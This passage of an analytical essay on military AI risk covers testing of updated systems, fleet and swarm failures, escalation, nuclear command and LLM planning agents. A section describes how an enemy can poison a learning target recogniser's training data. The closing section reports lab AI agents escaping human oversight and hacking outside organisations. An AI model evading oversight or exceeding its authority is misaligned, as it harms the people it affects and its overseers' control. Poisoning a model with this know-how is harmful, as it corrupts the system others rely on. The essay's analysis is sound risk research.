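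Even if no pilot had to intervene in any of the X-62A's 21 flights, the true rate of intervention could still be as high as about 13 per cent per flight. But the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight. Strictly speaking, each flight tested a different version, and one flight without an intervention shows almost nothing about how often a pilot would have to intervene with that version.

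That is too strict, because most of the software stayed the same from one flight to the next and the safety system did not change at all. Old trials keep some of their value after an update, but there is no exact way to calculate how much. Suppose engineers cut the weight of all earlier trials by a fifth at each update, then run 300 new ones. After the first update, the 3,000 original trials and the 300 new ones count as 2,700 trials. After many updates the total settles at 1,500, half as many as when the weapon was new, even though the weapon may have improved with every update. The failure rate could then be as high as 20 in 10,000 even if every trial was clean.

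Shield AI's agents fly millions of simulated dogfights a day, enough to push 3 ÷ *n* close to zero. But the result applies only to failures that the simulator can produce. Before engineers added the structural limits, even a billion simulated flights would not have revealed an overloaded wing. Results against one opponent may also be a poor guide to results against the next, since Pope and colleagues found that their policies' performance depended on the opponent and the starting positions. Similarly, 3,000 trials against the same decoy in the same field are not independent, so the formula makes the weapon look safer than it is.

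### Retesting under Directive 3000.09

Section 3 of the Department of Defense directive requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, including analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". It also requires testers to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new input data. Any change made after the initial operational tests must undergo suitable testing to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. The department's test director can order extra tests of each new or revised "operating state" (a status the system can be in). A change in how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

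The tractor drone might have four states: search, track, attack and abort. If engineers let it resume searching after an aborted attack, they change how it moves between states, and the test director might order a full retest. If they retrain its detector on 10,000 new pictures, the states and the links between them stay the same, but the drone may attack different vehicles. The general rule on changes still covers the retraining, although the more specific rules fit hand-written software better than a neural network.

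A previously approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, targets or other listed features "substantially differ" from those of the approved version, so that it falls outside the earlier approval. The 2023 text sets no numerical limit for a substantial difference. A system that learned continually could change a little after every mission and become very different from the approved version without any single change being substantial. Comparing each version with the approved one, instead of with the one before it, would detect this.

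Fast updates and thorough testing both improve safety, but testing delays updates. If crews report that a drone attacks ambulances, they must use the faulty version or go without the drones while engineers test the correction. If engineers skip the tests, the correction may stop the attacks on ambulances but cause attacks on fire engines. Automated tests, which the directive favours wherever feasible, shorten the delay but cover only the situations that somebody has programmed. The X-62A team could update quickly because its safety system and two people in the cockpit caught errors that testing had missed, but a drone without an antenna has neither safeguard.

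### When the enemy supplies the training data

An enemy can fool a drone's static model with camouflage or a decoy, but the effect usually ends when the drone looks at something else. If the model learns from what the drone sees, the enemy can also change the model's later behaviour. Eckersley calls this data poisoning, in which an adversary creates examples that make a system less accurate as it learns from them.

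An enemy can mislead a learning system even with correctly labelled examples. Suppose a system has seen 200 vehicles under farm tarpaulins, 20 of them military, and estimates from these cases alone that a covered vehicle has a 10 per cent chance of being military. The enemy then drives tanks under tarpaulins past its cameras until it has recorded 300 more sightings, all correctly labelled. The estimate rises to 320 out of 500, or 64 per cent. When the enemy withdraws its tanks, the system applies that estimate to the covered vehicles still on the road, which belong to farmers. A real network combines many more features, but it can learn a false association in much the same way.

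A system can also corrupt its own training data. If it learns from records that count a tractor as a destroyed armoured vehicle, it will treat the mistake as a correct example and become more confident that the next tractor is an armoured vehicle.

When a system is retrained between missions, people can catch a bad update before it is used. They can check where the training images came from, test the new version on old images with known answers, and go back to the previous version if it does worse. They can't do this when a drone updates itself during a mission without a radio link. If forty drones learn separately, each could also end up with a different failure rate and very few trials from which to estimate it.

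### Ten projects and three "don't knows"

Testing before deployment cannot cover everything, so someone has to monitor a system after it is deployed. In a report of 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, examined ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including weapons and tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions.

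Three of the ten officials who answered for these projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's six "responsible AI" tenets, which include real-time monitoring. Six had identified risks in using their project in an operational environment.

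Six teams identified risks, which is mildly reassuring because a team that finds none may not have looked. The three "don't know" answers are more worrying, but some projects were at an early stage, and an official may reasonably not know what will happen years later. Answers from ten selected projects also cannot establish a rate for the other 300. The tenets come from a 2021 memo and are not binding, but Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring for the weapons it covers.

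Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office meant to help had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that time, four parts of the department had problems that more collaboration might have eased. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the Pentagon agreed to GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to act on staffing, but had carried out neither by 22 October. In January, Defense Secretary Hegseth had said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

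### Updating or freezing

Freezing a model does not preserve its certification for long against an enemy who adapts, because the model can become less safe even if its parameters stay the same. At a threshold of 0.7, the drone in the earlier example let through eight armoured vehicles and five other candidates, so 38 per cent of its candidates were wrong. If new camouflage hides half of the armoured vehicles, the drone lets through four of them and the same five others, and 56 per cent are wrong. The 3,000 clean trials also become weaker evidence of safety when the enemy changes, as they do when the parameters change.

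Retraining might bring the number of armoured vehicles found back up to eight, but if the new camouflage resembles farm tarpaulins, it might also raise the number of other vehicles wrongly identified as targets from five to ten. The share of wrong candidates would still be 56 per cent, but the drones could strike twice as many wrong vehicles. An army that measured only the number of armoured vehicles found would count this as a success.

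The case for freezing a model is strongest during a mission. Every copy behaves as the model did in testing, at least under the same conditions. Crews can learn its weaknesses, and investigators can run the same version again after an accident. Engineers can still retrain it between missions, as they did with the X-62A, if they test each version before it flies. How well this works depends on how quickly they can retrain and test it. According to Search, training for the X-62A programme could take years, although one team managed it within six months, and an enemy can change its camouflage in a day.

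Continual learning is easier to justify for some functions than for others. Software that adjusts to a damaged wing gets immediate feedback from the aircraft's movements, and a system that does not learn can take over if the software goes wrong. A target recogniser often gets no reliable feedback, and an enemy may supply misleading feedback to make it learn the wrong thing.

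## How one failure spreads across fleets and between opponents

Freezing a drone's software makes every copy behave alike, so every copy can make the same mistake. How much harm that could cause depends on what stops the weapons when their owners cannot. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, point out that an autonomous weapon still needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance after people lose control of it. They therefore compare a single rogue platform to an industrial accident rather than a catastrophe. They worry instead about software agents in computer networks, which don't have these limits.

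### The ceiling on one weapon

The number of mistaken strikes a weapon can make is at most the smaller of two figures:

- the ammunition it carries
- its rate of fire multiplied by the time until somebody stops it

The tractor drone carries one warhead, so it can make at most one strike, whether or not anyone can recall it. An air-defence battery can make more. Suppose it has 24 missiles ready, fires one every ten seconds, and begins to classify every aircraft as an incoming missile. It will run out after four minutes. A crew that stops it after one minute limits it to about six launches, but a crew that needs ten minutes prevents none. If four missiles in five hit, the full 24 would destroy about 19 aircraft. The battery then can't fire again until people reload it.

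This limits the number of shots much more firmly than the number of deaths. If the 19 aircraft were two-seat fighters, 38 people would be at risk, but if they were airliners with 200 people aboard each, 3,800 would be. The Vincennes killed 290 people in one engagement. Industrial accidents can also kill many people, as the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Dubber and Lazar's comparison is still useful because an industrial accident ends and does not spread.

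In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a system could do before a person corrects it. He compares weapons that could all use the same radar-seeking sensor. The HARM, an American missile that crews fire at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, so it has far more opportunity to find a wrong target, though it too can hit only one target. A reusable drone with several missiles might stay up for 8 to 24 hours. If a person had to approve each shot, a faulty sensor would probably waste one missile before the operator noticed. Without that approval, the drone could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

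A weapon that does not respond to its crew can do harm without firing, because friendly forces would have to stay out of its way. Scharre credits John Borrie, a UN disarmament researcher, with comparing such a weapon to a mad guard dog. But this harm also ends when the weapon runs out of fuel.

A much larger disaster would therefore need many weapons to fail at once, or a failure that makes other people's weapons fire.

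### The same flaw in every copy

Suppose an army flies 1,000 drones a day, and each has a 1 per cent chance of attacking a friendly vehicle. If the errors are independent, the drones will attack about ten friendly vehicles a day and very rarely more than 20. Now suppose that all the errors come from one flaw in the shared software, which some condition triggers on one day in a hundred. The average is still ten a day, but all the attacks happen on the day the flaw is triggered, when the drones attack 1,000 friendly vehicles. A test that measured only the average error rate could not distinguish the two fleets.

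Scharre calls the second outcome mass fratricide, and considers it a risk that human forces hardly face, because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same time. This is largely right, though shared training and displays can also lead people to make the same mistakes, as with the Patriot crews.

Most real fleets would fall between the two extremes. A flaw that appears only in snow affects only the drones over snow, and drones over different roads see different vehicles. But an enemy who discovers the trigger can supply it wherever it likes. Scharre describes a study in which neural networks were more than 99.6 per cent confident that patterns that looked to people like static or wavy lines were animals or other objects. If a pattern like that made one drone attack its own side's trucks, it could work on every drone with the same network. A soldier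 who heard a radio order to attack friendly forces, by contrast, would probably take it for an enemy trick.

Safeguards can also share a weakness. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 emergencies and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million. If one emergency in 1,000 disables all three, they fail together about a thousand times as often. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Scharre's example is the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011. It had backup generators in case it lost power and 30-foot walls in case of floods, but the same earthquake cut off the grid and sent waves of more than 40 feet over the walls, which disabled 12 of the 13 generators. Jamming could similarly affect a drone by disrupting its satellite navigation, so that it strays into the wrong area, and blocking the recall order at the same time.

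An army can limit the number of strikes a shared flaw affects by launching drones in waves. If it sends 50 drones and checks what they hit before sending the next 50, the flaw affects 50 strikes instead of 1,000. Running two independently developed recognition programs would also help, although programs trained on similar pictures may fail in similar ways. Both measures take time or money, and launching in waves works only if somebody can see the results.

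### Errors that pass through a swarm

The drones in a swarm coordinate by responding to one another, so an error in one can become an input to the next. Swarms of some kind already exist. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated 103 small Perdix drones that it said could make collective decisions and adapt their formation (Altmann and Sauer, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, 2017). Israel used drone swarms in Gaza in May 2021 to find, identify and strike targets, according to *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023).

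Suppose each drone that detects a tank reports it to five neighbours, and every neighbour that accepts the report passes it on to five more. If each accepts a false report with probability 0.1, the first mistaken drone misleads 0.5 others on average, those mislead 0.25, and so on. The error dies out after affecting about two drones, including the first. If the probability is 0.3, each misled drone misleads 1.5 more on average, and the error can spread through the whole swarm. Engineers might have raised the probability for a good reason, such as finding camouflaged tanks. Each drone might also pass its tests if it is tested alone, because it then has no neighbours to mislead.

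This is what people usually mean by unplanned or emergent behaviour in a swarm, and it can happen without any drone having goals of its own. Testing can't easily rule it out because 103 drones form 5,253 pairs and far more groups of three or more. Evidence from combat is thin, and there is no well-documented case of an armed swarm running out of control. The ceiling still applies, since 103 single-use drones can make at most 103 strikes.

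Maas and colleagues would count a drone swarm attack as a global catastrophe if it killed at least a million people across several regions of the world. They cite an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre that small anti-personnel drones might cost $100 each. If half of them succeeded and delivery doubled the cost, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million, and killing a million would cost about $400 million. Maas and colleagues doubted that production could reach this scale soon, partly because a 2019 forecast predicted that the world would buy only about 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. The war in Ukraine has made that forecast obsolete. If Russia used 30 a day, which is within the "dozens" of autonomous Molniya drones reported around Zaporizhzhia, it would use 2,000 in just over two months.

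Their conclusion is better supported for loss of control than for deliberate attack. A government might choose to build and launch a million lethal drones, but it is hard to see how a fault could lead to that, because people would first have to make, arm, transport and release them.

### When each side answers the other

An exchange of fire between two armies could do much more damage than a failure confined to one fleet, because one side's mistake can cause the other to fire too. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms close together during a political crisis. Each has to react to signs of an attack within a split second, or risk being destroyed before it can respond. The first shot could be set off by a glint of sunlight that the software mistakes for a rocket flame, or by a sudden movement of the other swarm. Neither army can test beforehand how the swarms would interact, because it would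 need the other's software. Scharre has since called such an exchange a "flash war", for example in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

A simple model shows when such an exchange grows. Side A attacks with a certain amount of force, and side B answers with *b* times what it received. A then answers with *a* times that. After *n* full rounds, the force of the opening attack has been multiplied by

(*a* × *b*)ⁿ

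If each side responds with 1.2 times the force it received, the force grows by 44 per cent after both have responded once, whereas at 0.9 times it shrinks by 19 per cent.

| How the sides respond | Force after 5 rounds | Force after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both with 1.2 times what they received | 6.2 | 38 |
| One with 1.2 times, the other with 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Both with 0.9 times | 0.35 | 0.12 |
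| Both with 1.2 times, then 0.9 after a pause at round 5 | 6.2 | 2.2 |

The opening attack counts as 1. If each reply is a fifth stronger than the attack it answers, attacks grow 38-fold. Whether they grow or shrink depends on the product of the two sides' factors. In the second row, one side's restraint ends the exchange even though the other always hits back harder. A false alarm can also start an exchange. If B's sensors report an attack that never happened, B still strikes back, and A replies by the same rule.

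Speed affects how far an exchange gets before people can intervene, but not whether it grows, because speed does not appear in the formula. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, the opening attack uses one, and each side answers every attack with 1.2 times as many missiles as it received. Both run out in the seventeenth round. Leaders would have about 17 hours to telephone each other if a round takes an hour, but only about 17 seconds if it takes a second.

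A forced pause does not stop escalation by itself, because force continues to grow from where it stopped if both sides resume with the same factors. In the last row of the table, the pause helps because people use it to order smaller replies. They could also use it to discover that a system had mistaken a glint of sunlight for the first attack. If each round takes a second, a ten-minute pause gives them useful time for both before the systems fight another 600 rounds or run out of ammunition. They would already have that time without a pause if each round took an hour.

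The model leaves out a great deal. Missiles take minutes to reach their targets however fast a computer decides, so rounds of one second are plausible only for jamming, cyber operations or weapons that are already very close together. Leaders do not retaliate in fixed proportions, and may stop at a border or before using a new kind of weapon. Most importantly, the automatic weapons now in wide use mostly shoot down incoming missiles, which does not hit the other side's forces and so gives it no attack to respond to. Altmann and Sauer note that some defensive systems can already target the source of incoming fire automatically, which, unlike interception, could trigger a response and keep the exchange going.

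They give a harmless example of such a loop from 2011, when two booksellers' pricing programs raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. The biologist Michael Eisen, who noticed it, worked out that one program set its price at 0.998 times the other's, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round of repricing therefore raised both prices by about 27%.

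### Two failures at machine speed

Financial markets provide the best evidence of how fast automatic systems affect each other. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. Other firms' programs bought some of the contracts and passed them back and forth, trading 27,000 in about 15 seconds, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Much of that volume was the same contracts changing hands, but the selling program was designed to sell more as volume rose, as if higher volume meant the market could absorb more.

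The Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m. the futures exchange automatically stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, according to the official report that Drum (2010) quotes in Mother Jones. The pause had given buyers time to return, but it had not fixed the selling program that regulators blamed, which went on selling until 2:51 as prices recovered. Advisers to the regulators later judged that the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short after important news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

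Outside researchers disputed the official explanation, and in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market that day. Scharre thinks several causes probably combined. The crash is therefore good evidence that automated traders can make a fall much worse, but weaker evidence that they can start one by themselves.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 2012 through a failure that involved no opponent. In late July, its staff installed new code incorrectly, which reactivated an old, defective function that could not recognise when it had filled an order. On 1 August, while processing 212 customer orders, the system sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes and traded in 154 stocks. The American market regulator, the SEC (2013), found that the firm had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving the system with those entering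 it. Another internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but they were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them that day.

Knight's failure resembles that of the malfunctioning air-defence battery, but Knight's system could send far more orders than a battery has missiles, and its staff took 45 minutes to stop it. An equivalent check on a weapon would compare the number of launches with the number of targets the crew had approved and lock the launcher when the two diverged.

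The comparison with financial markets understates the danger in war. Exchanges can halt trading for everyone, and after the 2010 crash they cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Nobody can reverse a missile strike, and Scharre points out that war has no arbiter who can call a time-out. Each army would have to build in its own pauses and accept the risk that the enemy keeps firing.

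The comparison with trading programs also overstates the danger. Those programs run all day and make money by reacting to each other, whereas armies choose when to arm their weapons, where to put them and what they may fire at, and can keep most of them switched off. A 2018 study, CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War*, argues that common fears about military AI overlook these controls, since armed forces use weapons as part of a larger process for applying force, and it considers the practical risk low. That is reasonable for a missile in storage, but less convincing for a drone that patrols a border during a crisis with permission to defend itself. Launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, whereas a commander can send out a patrol hoping that nothing will happen. Scharre observes that sending an autonomous patrol could in effect delegate the decision to start hostilities to the machine.

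### Whether wars become easier to start

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that autonomous weapons could make war more common even if they do exactly what their owners want. If machines replace soldiers, an attacking government loses fewer of its own people and faces less opposition at home. A strong state could invade a weak one with less political backlash, and rivals of similar strength might fight more small conflicts, any of which could escalate. The effect would grow as weapons improve and replace more soldiers.

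If autonomous weapons halved the deaths in an average war but tripled the number of wars, total deaths would rise by half, even though each war would look more humane. Simmons-Edler and colleagues do not estimate these numbers, and nobody yet has the data to. They argue mainly from political incentives and earlier military technologies. Altmann and Sauer share the concern, but caution that a government is not more likely to use a weapon just because it is cheap.

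Losing a machine can also make restraint easier. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would have killed about 150 people in return for an unmanned aircraft. In war games with military officers and other security professionals, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft, but responded less forcefully to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. In terms of the model, unmanned weapons may produce more opening attacks and smaller replies. Major war could become more or less likely depending on which effect is larger, and the result could differ between a drone lost over the sea and one that has just bombed a city.

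### Accidents that nobody could have predicted

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that better engineering, the usual answer to common flaws and runaway exchanges, will never be enough for some systems. He called an accident "normal" if it follows from the nature of the system, even if it is rare. Such accidents are inevitable over a long enough time in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads too fast for people to stop it.

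His main example, which Scharre retells, was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut down two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown it. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open, while its own indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck relief valve. Each fault was ordinary and preventable, but nobody had anticipated the combination.

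By Perrow's two tests, the tractor drone is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so an engineer could list most of the ways it might fail. A network of sensors, target-recognition software, launchers and headquarters is both complex and tightly coupled. The Patriot units of 2003 were close to such a network. The war's 60 batteries and 41,000 coalition sorties allow up to 2.46 million pairings of a battery with a friendly flight. If each pairing had a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a shootdown, two or three shootdowns would be expected, and there were two. The chance of none would have been less than one in ten.

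The second accident also supports Perrow's warning that safety measures add complexity, because it grew out of the standby order that followed the first.

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that some organisations run dangerous, complex systems for years with remarkably few accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations, and studied air traffic control, nuclear power plants and American aircraft carriers. On a carrier's deck, even a junior sailor who sees something wrong can stop a landing. Crews train constantly, check each other's work, and earn praise for reporting their own errors. This research suggests that Hawley was right to want better training for Patriot crews.

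Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No accidental nuclear explosion had occurred, which seemed to support the Berkeley group's theory, but Sagan found so many close calls, some caused by safety measures, that he leaned towards Perrow's.

The disagreement is partly about how much slack and practice a system allows. A carrier's crew can land aircraft every day, see at once what went wrong and wave off the next pilot. Two armies' automatic systems might first meet in a real crisis, with an enemy trying to cause errors and no time for a junior operator to object. The habits of a reliable organisation can still make each system safer before a crisis. They can also loosen the coupling between the systems, for example by keeping automatic weapons far enough apart that a false alarm on one side does not reach the other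 within seconds.

### Nuclear warning and retaliation

A single nuclear weapon could kill hundreds of thousands of people, so the logistics limit offers little protection if a fault leads to a launch. Even a simple, narrow AI system could cause such a launch. Maas and colleagues therefore see a much greater danger of global catastrophe from combining AI with nuclear weapons than from drone swarms.

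On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system whose only function was to detect missile launches reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report the attack to his superiors. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve more than five missiles, and reported a malfunction instead. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm.

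Petrov's reasoning took account of how rare real attacks are. If a warning system gives one false alarm a year and a real attack comes once in a century, about 100 alarms out of 101 are false, even if the system never misses an attack. Programmers could have written that into the software, along with the rule that five missiles are too few for a real attack, but only if they had thought of it before the alarm. Scharre acknowledges that nobody knows what Soviet headquarters would have done if Petrov had reported an attack. Its commanders might have waited for ground radars, which would have shown nothing. They could also have contacted Washington on the hotline, but an American denial would have proved little, because an attacker would deny it too.

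The Soviet Union then automated part of its retaliation. Its Perimeter system, known in the West as the Dead Hand, entered service in the mid-1980s. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* describes how it was meant to work. Leaders would activate it in a crisis. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the high command, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Accounts differ on whether a version without the officers ever existed. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter was still in service.

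Perimeter may have made a mistaken war less likely in one respect. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even after his own death has less reason to launch before finding out whether a warning is real. But a single nuclear explosion in Moscow, from an accident or a terrorist's bomb, could meet both of the system's automatic conditions by triggering the sensors and cutting off the high command. If leaders had already activated the system, the officers in the bunker would be the only remaining safeguard, and they would have less information than Petrov had.

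Dubber and Lazar are somewhat reassured that nuclear-armed states seem to agree on keeping AI out of launch authority. The United States, Britain and France committed to this in 2022, and in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In October 2026 India told a UN committee that humans should make that decision, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

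These are political statements, and attempts to go further have met resistance. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Because the resolution covers entire systems and not just the launch decision, a government could vote against it and still intend to leave that decision to people. In early December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons made a similar appeal at a conference that none of the nuclear-armed states attended, WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure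 human control of all weapons* reports.

Older nuclear agreements are weakening too. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026, and the May 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus, according to UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan's Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* (2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon plans to integrate nuclear command and communications into a wider network that uses AI to sort and analyse information for commanders, according to Fujimoto and Benz's *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

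A promise that a human will decide does not cover the software that supplies the human's information. If a president has ten minutes, and AI has combined the satellite and radar data into one confident assessment, the president formally makes the decision, but it may depend almost entirely on the software. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that psychology and organisational behaviour will affect nuclear risk from AI more than the technology itself. Petrov doubted his system partly because it was new. Doubt may be much harder for an officer trained to trust a system that has been right for twenty years.

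## General-purpose models as military planners and cyber agents

Armed forces have begun using large language models, general-purpose systems trained on huge amounts of text, to help prepare commanders' decisions. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an AI agent built on the same model can plan a task, use other programs and keep going until the task is done. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* compares a chatbot that suggests when to visit Italy with an agent that books the flights and the hotel. In an army, such an agent would not itself be a weapon, but it could direct narrow weapons.

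### From an order to a list of strikes

Suppose a brigade commander types, "Stop the enemy moving armour over the river tonight." A planning agent searches recent drone video with the same recognition software that mistook a tractor for a tank. It uses a mapping program to find which bridges can carry a tank, checks a database for available drones, and drafts three options. After the commander picks one, the agent sends target areas and launch times to the drone crews. If a bridge turns out to be down already, it revises the plan around the next crossing.

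Every program the planner calls is narrow, but the planner and these programs together can pursue an outcome for hours and try another plan when the first fails. Unlike the recogniser, the planner might pass Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent, since it could drop an action after learning that it no longer worked.

Combining the programs can also produce errors that tests of each part would miss. At a threshold of 0.7, the recogniser in the earlier example labelled 13 objects as armoured vehicles, five of them wrongly. If the planner reports "13 armoured vehicles near the crossing", it has counted the labels correctly but left out the confidence scores, and the commander overestimates the force.

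Orders in ordinary language are also ambiguous. An order to "stop" a group of tanks could mean destroying the bridges, mining the roads or striking the tanks in the village where they are parked. A staff officer might know that the commander needs the bridges next week, but a model might not. When a crew programs a drone directly, it has to choose a target class, an area and a time limit, and may notice a problem while doing so. If a planning model fills in those settings itself, the crew may lose that chance to catch the problem.

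### What the Pentagon has announced and what it uses

On 25 June 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, launched Agent Network. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the programme's agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The main contractors are Palantir, which runs the Maven targeting software, and Lumbra, a newer company. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists military decision-making and predictive targeting among the first uses.

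The department promised rigorous testing but published no results with the launch, so the announcement provides almost no evidence of how well the agents perform. It is good evidence of what the Pentagon wants them to do.

Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports doubts about the reliability of AI agents. Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, argues that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each word or part of a word, so it must fail at tasks that need more. This limits a model that works alone, but an AI planner can pass hard calculations to an ordinary program. A Pentagon intelligence security official said that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

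The Pentagon already has more than 100,000 staff-created AI agents to track, and they handle about 25,000 sessions a day, according to Williams in *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents*. At that rate, a one-in-a-million fault would occur about nine times a year. These agents do routine office work on unclassified networks, so their number doesn't measure how much the military uses AI to plan attacks. Nor does the number of people using GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, which Nichols (2026) puts at 1.5 million in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*. The portal, which already offered Google's Gemini, added ChatGPT and Grok in August, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

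On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use" (Department of War, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was not among them, but its tools were already on classified networks and American forces had used them in operations against Iran, according to a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV. This confirms that a general-purpose model was used in wartime, but not which tasks it did or whether it worked as an agent.

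Companies describe more ambitious uses. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post for the contractor Scale AI, Tadross and Jonker (2026) promise "living plans" that repair themselves as the battle changes. They say that American war plans now take two years to write, and that agents "will be designed to" run thousands of simulations overnight to test new ones. Scale is developing such tools through Thunderforge, a Pentagon planning project. The post is a supplier's description of a future product, so it is weak evidence that any commander has relied on one.

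### Planners under rules written for weapons

Directive 3000.09 does not cover software that only recommends targets, so a planning model could shape most of an attack without the senior review that a loitering munition needs. Suppose the model gives a commander three options, each with 40 vehicles to attack, and the commander approves the second. A person has selected those 40 targets, so drones that attack only them count as semi-autonomous. But the model had already narrowed perhaps 300 vehicles to 40 for each option, and thousands of possible plans to three.

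The Pentagon says that its AI, including Agent Network, does not select or strike targets by itself. This can be true in the directive's sense of "select", because a commander makes the final choice, even if software has done most of the selecting in the ordinary sense. If the commander instead approved attacks on "any armour that approaches the river", the drones would choose targets within that class and would count as autonomous, so a small change in the wording of a typed order could change the weapon's legal category.

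The directive's retesting requirement also suits planners poorly, because it applies when engineers change a weapon. A planner's behaviour can change when a supplier replaces the language model, an officer rewrites its standing instructions, or someone connects it to another database. None of these changes alters the drone's own software, so the drone's reviewers may have no reason to test it with the changed planner.

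The White House memorandum of June 2026 applies more broadly because it sets standards for AI in general. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Michael Horowitz, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, interprets the memorandum as requiring systems that people can shut off as soon as they go wrong. An army can easily switch off a planner that runs on its own servers, but orders the planner has already sent to 40 drones stay in force until someone cancels them. Horowitz welcomes the memorandum's emphasis on commanders' responsibility for AI. This emphasis makes clear who must answer for a bad strike, but a commander still cannot check 40 targets in two minutes.

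### Agents that worked around restrictions

The best evidence of how such agents fail comes from civilian companies. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) refers to high-profile incidents in which agents from leading AI laboratories escaped human oversight and hacked outside organisations. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, count two July incidents as loss of control. One occurred while OpenAI was evaluating a model and involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute reported the other.

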